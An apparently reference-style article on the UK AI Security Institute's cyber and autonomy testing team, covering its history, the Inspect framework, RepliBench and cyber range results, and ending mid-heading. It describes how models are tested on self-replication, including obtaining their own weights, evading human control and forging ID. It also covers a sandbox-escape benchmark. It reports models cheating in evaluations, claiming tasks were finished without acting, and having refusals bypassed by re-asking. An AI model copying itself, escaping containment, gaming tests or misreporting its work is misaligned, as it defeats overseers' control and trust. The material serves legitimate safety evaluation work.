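# The UK AI Security Institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team and its research on frontier cyber capabilities

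## The team, its people and its testing tools

The Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team (CAST) is a research group in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI for dangers to national security and the public. The team measures how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks and how well they can work without a person directing each step. It tests both frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025.

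The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a standing job advert for the team, lists what staff do day to day. They build simulated networks for models to attack and run pre-deployment tests, in which a developer gives the institute access to a model before public release. They also investigate odd behaviour, such as models cheating in evaluations, and pressing research questions, such as how capable open-weight models have become. The institute publishes much of this research in its own name, without crediting CAST or any other team.

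### Why a government tests for attack skills

A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it or a criminal exploit it. Developers test their models for such skills, but they also profit from releasing them. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the AI Security Institute's predecessor, argued in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The institute gave two more reasons in a later job advert, *Cybersecurity Engineer*. Such testing matters to national security and needs coordination between government, industry and foreign partners. Cyber skills are also a common bottleneck in other dangers from AI. For example, a system that escaped its developer's control would probably have to break into computers to keep running.

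The AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as "not a regulator" but a secondary check. It gives developers feedback but does not certify any system as safe, and it leaves release decisions to the company. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can tailor a model to the tests, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Its access to models came from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where nine leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before and after release.

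### From the Taskforce to a single team

The Taskforce started with almost no technical staff. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. The Taskforce therefore relied on outside organisations. For cyber attacks, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits, where Heidy Khlaaf led the work. For autonomy, it turned to ARC Evals, a non-profit since renamed METR, which had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

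Trail of Bits studied how much a language model would help a novice attack a computer system. The firm's experts divided an attack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as discovering a vulnerability or smuggling data out, and scored models on each task against expert performance. The AI Safety Institute concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks. But the scores were based on expert judgement, and the study had no comparison group of people working without a model, so it could not show how much a novice would gain.

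Another early project concerned autonomy as much as cyber capabilities. For the Bletchley summit, the Taskforce and METR demonstrated an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Its only instruction was to steal a student volunteer's login details. The agent made a plan, researched its target accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from.

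A week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a permanent AI Safety Institute to continue the work, as the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) recorded in its second progress report. The institute planned separate teams for cyber and autonomy. In January 2024 it advertised for a Cyber Misuse Evaluations Lead, to build a team testing models' attack skills and the help they gave novices, and a Loss of Control Evaluations Lead, to build a team studying self-copying and uncontrolled self-improvement. The third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), also put "cyber offense capabilities" under misuse and gave autonomous systems a separate heading.

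The public record does not show exactly when the institute joined the two or when it first used the name CAST. The AI Security Institute's undated advert *Cyber Security researcher* refers to a "Cyber Evaluations Team", and in May 2025 the trade association techUK (2025) wrote of the institute's "Autonomous Systems work stream". The name CAST appears in recruitment adverts from early 2026, so the merger probably took place between May 2025 and early 2026. The institute's website files a post from August 2024 under "Cyber & Autonomous Systems", but that label may well have been added later.

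### Staff and leadership

The institute describes the team as a mix of generalists and technical staff who came from Meta, Amazon, the data-analysis company Palantir, the trading firm Jane Street and DSTL, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Most job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. Civil service pay scales alone would not reach those figures, so the institute adds a "technical allowance" to a base salary. At the top level, the allowance is £68,525 of the £145,000. Even so, Hogarth admitted in 2023 that the government could not match what AI companies pay and would have to compete "on mission".

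According to the *Cybersecurity Engineer* advert, an engineer on the team spends about 60% of their time designing tests, 30% on the computing infrastructure that runs them, and 10% on research and writing. One sample project is to make simulated networks more realistic by adding simulated users and the monitoring data that a real company's defenders would have.

In early 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Head of Cyber and Autonomous Systems* at a salary of £105,000, two levels below the top of the scale in the team's other adverts. The head decides what evidence the government needs about cyber and autonomy risks and oversees the tests that supply it. The head also judges how each result should change the institute's estimate of risk, and represents the institute to AI companies and the intelligence services. In the advert, the institute calls CAST a "portfolio" of several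 teams within the larger Research Unit 2, although elsewhere it calls CAST one team.

The team's adverts don't name its current head or any previous one. Hogarth's progress reports introduce senior researchers, including the research directors Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, but these researchers held institute-wide posts, and the reports don't link them to CAST. The institute's first director was Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office before the Frontier AI Taskforce recruited him in 2023. Adam Beaumont succeeded him, followed by Henry de Zoete.

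### The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre

When the institute began, Britain already had a public body for cyber defence, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute measures what AI models can do, while the NCSC advises organisations on how to protect themselves. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from two ministers to businesses in April 2026, cited the institute's tests as evidence that the threat was growing and referred readers to the NCSC for guidance and its free Early Warning service. The protective steps it recommended were the same ones that organisations should take against ordinary attacks.

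In March 2026 the two bodies also published a joint post on the NCSC's website about how defenders can use AI. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* summarises the post as saying that AI can help harden systems before an attack, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. The two bodies held that organisations which lay the groundwork now can keep an advantage over attackers as models improve.

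A pilot later that spring put the first of those uses into practice. Specialists from both bodies worked with nine government organisations to scan the government's published source code with frontier models. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month, for £13,000 in model usage. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had contained them; others were new, and the departments fixed all the critical ones. The pilot is also relevant to interpreting the institute's own tests. The Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the institute's parent department, warned that a model with a high benchmark score is not necessarily good at finding and fixing real flaws. It found that how a team divided up the work mattered more than which leading model it used.

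### Puzzles, ranges, scaffolds and token budgets

One of the two main forms of the institute's cyber tests is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle. For example, a test designer might build a web page for an imaginary library, with a box for searching the catalogue, and hide a "flag", the words "blue heron 42", in a part of the database closed to visitors. The page has a flaw that lets whatever a visitor types pass straight to the database as part of a command. A model that spots the flaw can type a command in place of a book title, read the flag and submit it. Grading is automatic because it only requires checking whether the model submitted the right words.

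A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must chain many steps across several machines. For example, a range might simulate a furniture company with four computers. The model starts in control of a receptionist's laptop, as if the receptionist had opened a malicious attachment. The laptop has a saved password for the file server. An old backup script on the file server contains an administrator's login, which opens the customer database, the model's goal. No single step has to be harder than the library puzzle. But nobody tells the model which machines exist or what to look for, and if it gets stuck on the file server, it never reaches the database. Designers can plant flags along the route to give credit for partial progress. One range in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, has nine flags.

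A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that turns it into an agent. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and feeds the result back, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. For cyber tests, the scaffold also supplies an attacker's usual tools, such as programs that record network traffic or take compiled software apart.

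The budget is a cap on tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In the furniture company, an agent with one million tokens might run out while searching the file server, but with ten million it might reach the database. A failed attempt therefore shows only that the model failed within that budget.

An experiment in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how much the scaffold matters. The institute's engineers spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, changing its instructions, its command-line tool and the way it handled long tasks, but not the model itself. With up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the institute's best scaffold needed only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used. Published scores are therefore closer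 to a lower bound on what a model can do, and the institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper limit.

### Inspect

The institute runs its tests on Inspect, its own software framework, which it released as open source in spring 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. In the institute's documentation, a test, or "task", combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. For the library puzzle, the dataset would hold the instructions to the model and the correct flag. The solver would be the agent, with its scaffold and tools. The scorer would compare the agent's answer with the flag and record a pass or a fail.

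During a test, the agent runs commands that nobody has checked beforehand, and in cyber tests many of these are attacks. Inspect therefore confines them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the outside access that the tester allows. The AI Security Institute's guide lists several kinds of sandbox, from Docker containers, which are light and quick to start, to full virtual machines run under Proxmox. Inspect can also run commercial agents such as Claude Code in place of the institute's own.

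The AI Security Institute also built Inspect Cyber, a package that extends Inspect and standardises the setup of cyber tests. The institute says that test designers previously spent their time on setup code, and other teams struggled to reproduce their results. To isolate agents, developers can connect Inspect to other kinds of sandbox through an extension interface, according to the institute's guide. A capable model might defeat this isolation, and in March 2026 the institute published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a container. The institute has also released a guide to the infrastructure for running such tests at scale. By its count, more than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect.

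### RepliBench

The team's best-known test of autonomy, *RepliBench* (spring 2025), measures a model's ability to copy itself across the internet. A copy running on rented or stolen computers, beyond its developer's reach, would be hard to shut down. *RepliBench* breaks self-replication into parts using fault tree analysis, an engineering method of starting from an outcome, listing what it requires, and dividing each requirement until it is small enough to test.

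Four abilities are at the top of the tree. The model must obtain its own weights (the numbers that define it), get money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep its access to them while avoiding human control. Below these are 20 evaluations, made up of 65 individual tasks according to the text of the institute's post, or 86 according to a caption. In one, the model signs up for a cloud computing account. In another, it forges a photograph and an identity card to get past a "know your customer" check, the kind banks use. In the most realistic evaluation, the model has to install a working copy of itself across a network of machines, and the copy then has to do the same. The evaluations simulate outside services, such as payment processors, where possible.

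The institute ran seven frontier models through the benchmark. Its main measure gave credit if any one of ten attempts succeeded. On that measure, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions were counted. Models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments well. Every model failed the identity check, often drawing a crude card out of simple shapes. Models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

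Some failures may have had little to do with ability, so the scores may understate what the models can do. Models reported tasks as finished without having taken any action, or skipped steps that looked ethically dubious. In other runs, a model identified its surroundings as a simulation and refused to continue.

The institute tested the component tasks of self-replication but never the whole process. A model that cannot do these tasks very probably cannot copy itself in the real world, and a developer could cite that in arguing that the model is safe to release. Success on every task is weaker evidence that a model can copy itself, because it might still fail to string the tasks together undetected.

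Scores have since risen steeply. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on average, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. The leading models did best at getting money and computing power, but still struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. Real replication requires every stage to work. If four stages each independently succeeded 60% of the time, a single attempt at all four would succeed about 13% of the time, though an agent free to retry would do better. The institute judged models of that generation unlikely to replicate outside controlled environments, and had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted.

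## Tests of individual models and the trend they show, 2024 to 2026

The institute published its first detailed test results in May 2024. AISI (2024) tested five publicly available language models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow instead of naming them. The cyber part had 105 capture-the-flag tasks: 83 from a competition for high-school students, 12 from one for university students, and ten that experts wrote privately. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

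The best models solved more than half of the high-school tasks. On the university tasks, they could sometimes work out what a compiled file did but made no progress on any other kind of problem. The models did about as well on the private puzzles as on the public competition puzzles, whose solutions might have been in their training data, so memory probably does not explain the scores.

In a separate test, the institute gave three of the models tasks to complete without human help, mostly in software engineering. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, would take an expert less than an hour. Long ones, such as building a web app, could take four to 20 hours. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks, and the institute did not test it on the long ones. On long tasks the models made good plans,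 but they did not test their work enough or go back to fix early mistakes.

### Joint tests with the United States

AISI announced in April 2024 that the UK and US institutes had agreed to test models together. The first model they reported on was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and they shared their findings with Anthropic before the model's release that October.

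The UK institute used 47 cyber tasks, 32 of them private, and asked experts to rate each by the skill a person would need. A "technical non-expert" is someone like a software engineer who knows little about security. A "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience, a practitioner has three to ten, and an expert has more. A model passed a task if any of ten attempts succeeded. The upgraded Sonnet passed 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks, against 82% for the earlier Sonnet and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of the 14 apprentice tasks, the upgraded Sonnet passed five (36%), the earlier Sonnet four (29%) and GPT-4o none. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the short public summary from US AISI and UK AISI, reports the apprentice scores as its UK cyber result.

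UK testers also helped the model with some tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. In one task, it repeatedly found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the third, a cryptographic one, even with hints. In another, a tester supplied the right strategy and a skeleton of the code, but the model still could not write a working attack. Someone who did not already know how to solve these tasks would probably have gained little from the model.

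The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. The upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of them and the best comparison model 35%, a difference within the margin of error. Cybench lists how long the first human team took to solve each challenge. None of the four models solved a challenge that had taken that team more than 75 minutes. Each attempt ended after 100 messages, but halving that limit lowered the upgraded Sonnet's success rate by less than 1%, so raising it seemed unlikely at the time to help much.

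The two institutes had only a short time to test OpenAI's model, and they may have put it at a disadvantage by using agents they had tuned to the Sonnet models. The UK tasks did not cover social engineering, writing malicious code or knowledge of critical infrastructure.

A month later the institutes tested OpenAI's o1. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 45% of the 40 public challenges in the US test, including three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. The best comparison model solved 35%. But on the UK institute's apprentice tasks, o1 scored 36% and the best comparison model scored 46%. The version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adapted their agents to help it recover from errors, but a version better suited to tools might have scored higher.

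### Two years of results in one report

AISI's next post on a single model's cyber skills was *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026. The institute's blog covered the cyber skills of 2025 models mainly through the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pools results from two years of testing without ranking models by name.

The AI Security Institute found that the best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The 50% is a stricter measure than the upgraded Sonnet's 36%, because it averages over all attempts, while Sonnet's figure counted a task as solved if the model succeeded once in ten attempts. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years of experience, though completing a single such task would be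 enough to qualify.

The institute's software tests showed a similar rise. On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. The length of cyber task that a model could complete in half of its attempts grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time.

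### How to estimate a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given probability. The institute took this measure from METR, the non-profit that had helped the Taskforce with its first autonomy tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, assigns each task a human time, which is how long a cyber expert would need to complete it. The testers run each model on the tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per task, and record how often it succeeds. Models tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so the testers fit a falling curve to the results. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to an 80% success rate.

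The usual choice is a logistic curve. If a task takes a person t minutes, the model's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here a reflects how able the model is and b how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The testers choose the a and b that best match the recorded successes and failures. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives log₂ t = (a − ln 4) / b. An imaginary model with a = 4.3 and b = 0.73 would succeed on about 93% of five-minute tasks, 80% of 16-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 19% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 16 minutes and its 50% horizon is about an hour, so a quoted horizon is hard to interpret unless its success rate is given.

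The institute estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. To estimate the trend, the testers fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the models that were the most capable of their time. A horizon that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(m/D) in m months.

In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Its November 2025 estimate had been every eight months. At the faster rate, a horizon starting at Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would double twice in 9.4 months, reaching 64 minutes. At the slower rate, it would reach about 36 minutes in the same period. Over a full year, the horizon would grow almost sixfold at the faster rate and less than threefold at the slower one.

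The two estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods. The trend in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes back to early 2023, while the newer one leaves out the years before reasoning models, when progress was slower.

### How reliable is the doubling time?

The human times are one source of error. The institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. If all the times were double their true values, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones. The evidence is weakest for long tasks, because only six last eight hours or more and the institute has few human timings for them.

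The tasks are also becoming too easy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. Testers can't estimate a model's time horizon accurately without tasks it often fails, and the longest task takes a person 12 hours. AISI could therefore say that both models had substantially exceeded the earlier trend, but not by how much. It left open whether they marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

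The estimate does not depend on any one model. When the institute left out each earlier model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's data on software tasks, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. METR uses different tasks, so the similar result is some evidence that the growth is not limited to the institute's puzzles. But the two organisations use similar methods and test many of the same models, so the agreement does not rule out a flaw in the method.

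Cheating could also affect the scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds a flag by a shortcut and the grader counts it as a pass, the score is a weaker measure of the skill the task was meant to test.

### What larger token budgets reveal

The 2.5-million-token cap makes models from different years comparable, but it also lowers their scores. By late 2025, the reason for expecting little from a bigger budget no longer held. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study from March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular tested older and newer models with much larger token budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long attempt so that the model can keep going. Both generations improved, but the newer models gained more.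 Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but took ten times as many extra tokens. A single run at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily afford that, but a testing body has to pay it for every attempt at every task by every model.

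*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including 71 of the institute's capture-the-flag tasks. Larger token budgets raised scores in software engineering, mathematics and general expert knowledge as well as in cyber tasks. In the cyber tests, the models learned whether they had completed the task and could keep trying, as a real attacker often can. Larger budgets did little to raise scores on a set of medical questions, where a model had no way to check its answers.

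A fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in summer 2026, compared the time each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. Agents needed thousands of tokens for a minute of human work and millions for an hour, and a week's work would take billions.

Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the estimated 80% horizon of the best models from roughly two hours to 14 hours. For models from the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap. An increase of that size would, for example, shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

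The 14-hour figure is less certain than the growth it illustrates. It is longer than the longest task in the set the institute described in May, so estimating it meant extending the curve beyond the data. The institute also wrote in May that horizons were impossible to calculate without the 2.5-million cap, because the models succeeded too often. The later study made an estimate possible by using a penalised fit, a statistical technique that rules out extreme curves when there are few failures. The result depends partly on how strong a penalty the researchers choose. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

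### Open-weight models

Developers can monitor the use of a closed model, ban users and withdraw it, but they lose those options once anyone can download the weights. Defenders therefore want to know how soon an open-weight model will match today's best closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates this delay by counting the months between the release of each open-weight model and the release of the closed models that score about the same.

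The institute ran two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the institute's cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute estimated the lag from these comparisons at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

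The shorter delay does not mean that open-weight models were about to catch up. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen, and neither open-weight model came close to them. The institute could not predict when open-weight models would match those jumps. The best closed models have also improved since then. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range by December.

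Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, an attempt of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused to attempt a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. They made no special effort to maximise either open-weight model's performance, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly.

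Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks. Beijing-based Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights later that month. The institute assessed the model jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, and they published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

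The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each weakness into an attack and earns credit for the stages it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which attackers can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses. Kimi K3 also completed one of the institute's simulated company networks in one of ten attempts.

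Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' capabilities, not whether the public versions would refuse. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the choice of tests, and the estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

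### Testing with other governments

The institute also works with counterparts in countries such as Japan, Canada and France through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise in testing agents, in which Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK led on cyber attacks. Testing agents was still new, so the members were more interested in problems with the test methods than in the models' scores. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on international best practice.

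The UK also has agreements with individual countries. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, ministers were to sign a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026 linking the UK institute with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Under it, the institutes share information on what frontier models can do, including in cyber attacks and defence, and work together on testing methods. They may also exchange staff.

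## Simulated company networks and the models that broke into them

AISI's cyber ranges test a whole attack, unlike the capture-the-flag tasks behind its time-horizon estimates, which test one skill at a time. Between April and December 2026, AISI reported results on three ranges, called The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a range that simulates a small company network with weak defences. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The designers built in a route for the attacker to find. They also gave the attacker access to the network from the start, so the range does not test whether a model could get in from outside.

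Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but they lead to an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. The attacker must also get through sections of ordinary IT. In a testimonial on *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the US security firm SpecterOps, AISI thanks the firm for designing and building the ranges used in this research.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap in the time-horizon tests, and Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to that limit. The model failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill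 with industrial equipment.

In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The institute concluded that its assessment of the most advanced capabilities could change between versions of the same model, without a new release.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. The news site gentic.news reported that AISI initially said the model succeeded in two of ten attempts, but AISI gave the figure as three of ten in its May post. AISI did not explain the change in that post, where it mentioned a newer version of Mythos Preview but not of GPT-5.5.

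### Zero Energy

By April AISI had concluded that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder one. SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate parts for corporate work, management, and research and development. Each has its own system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software on the machines looks for malicious activity.

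The designers planted no route through Zero Energy's defences, so a model had to find weaknesses they had not intended. A failure might have meant only that the network was secure, whereas the designers knew that The Last Ones had a solution. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details and no internet access. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

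AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI noted that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have changed the result.

| Range | Model | Reported (2026) | Attempts completed | 95% interval | Other measures |
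|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | Average 16 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Average 22 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, initial figure | Spring | 2 of 10 | 6–51% | |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later figure | May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | |
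| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | None | | Stuck in the IT sections |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 finished runs | 74–100% | Median 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | Median 15.4 hours, $168 |

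GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost less than half as much. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the newer model's test to 10–13 November, before OpenAI released the model. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

The two models also formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. AISI judged Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but could not quantify the difference.

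### How much can ten attempts show?

A handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate of how often a model would succeed. The intervals in the table come from the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a small sample. If a model succeeds at a rate p̂ in n attempts, the method keeps every true success rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The right-hand side is 1.96 standard errors, the usual margin for 95% confidence. When every attempt succeeds, p̂ is 1 and the condition simplifies to p ≥ n / (n + 1.96²). For 12 attempts, the minimum is 12 / 15.84, or 76%. A model that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 7% chance of succeeding on all 12.

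Three successes in ten attempts could come from a model that nearly always fails or from one that succeeds more often than not. The interval also overlaps heavily with the one for six in ten. By Fisher's exact test, two equally able versions of Mythos Preview would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time, so the scores on The Last Ones are weak evidence that the newer version was better at that range. The one-attempt discrepancy over GPT-5.5 hardly changes the estimate of its ability.

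The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, two equally able models would get results this different only about once in 455 cases. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure makes little difference, giving an interval of 65–99%.

These intervals account only for random variation between attempts at the same range. All 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra faced the same network, with the same design and faults, so the results do not show that the model could take over 76% of hardened networks.

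### From the range to a real network

One of those faults, a misconfigured router, let the models reach Zero Energy's protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI therefore treats the runs as attacks by someone who already has a foothold, although the models had no login details. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also start after the intruder has gained access, so none of the three ranges has shown a model breaking into a hardened company from outside. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test attacks from outside separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

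The designers had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets, because it did not work well with the range's virtual machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company with Credential Guard and current updates would have been a harder target, though nobody has measured how much harder.

The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins. It had no real users and none of the old, neglected systems that companies accumulate. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the small size could hinder an attacker by leaving fewer ways in, or help by leaving less to navigate.

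The lack of human defenders is probably a bigger gap. In April AISI had said that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has automated security software, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, so an attacker could fail and try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. If a security team were watching, the first failure might alert it. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took longer than 15 hours, which would give the team time to act if it noticed the intrusion.

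Public users of the model also face safeguards that the testers had switched off. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round those safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The range results are a better guide to what an attacker could do with a stolen copy of the model, or an open-weight model of similar ability, than to what an ordinary customer could do.

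Despite these limits, AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve a model's performance, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The argument is sound as a claim about skill, because the models did take over this network and may be capable of more, but it does not set a minimum risk for real companies. A repaired router or an alert security team could lower the success rate, and AISI accepts that the test did not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network.

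### Two tests of "hardened" targets

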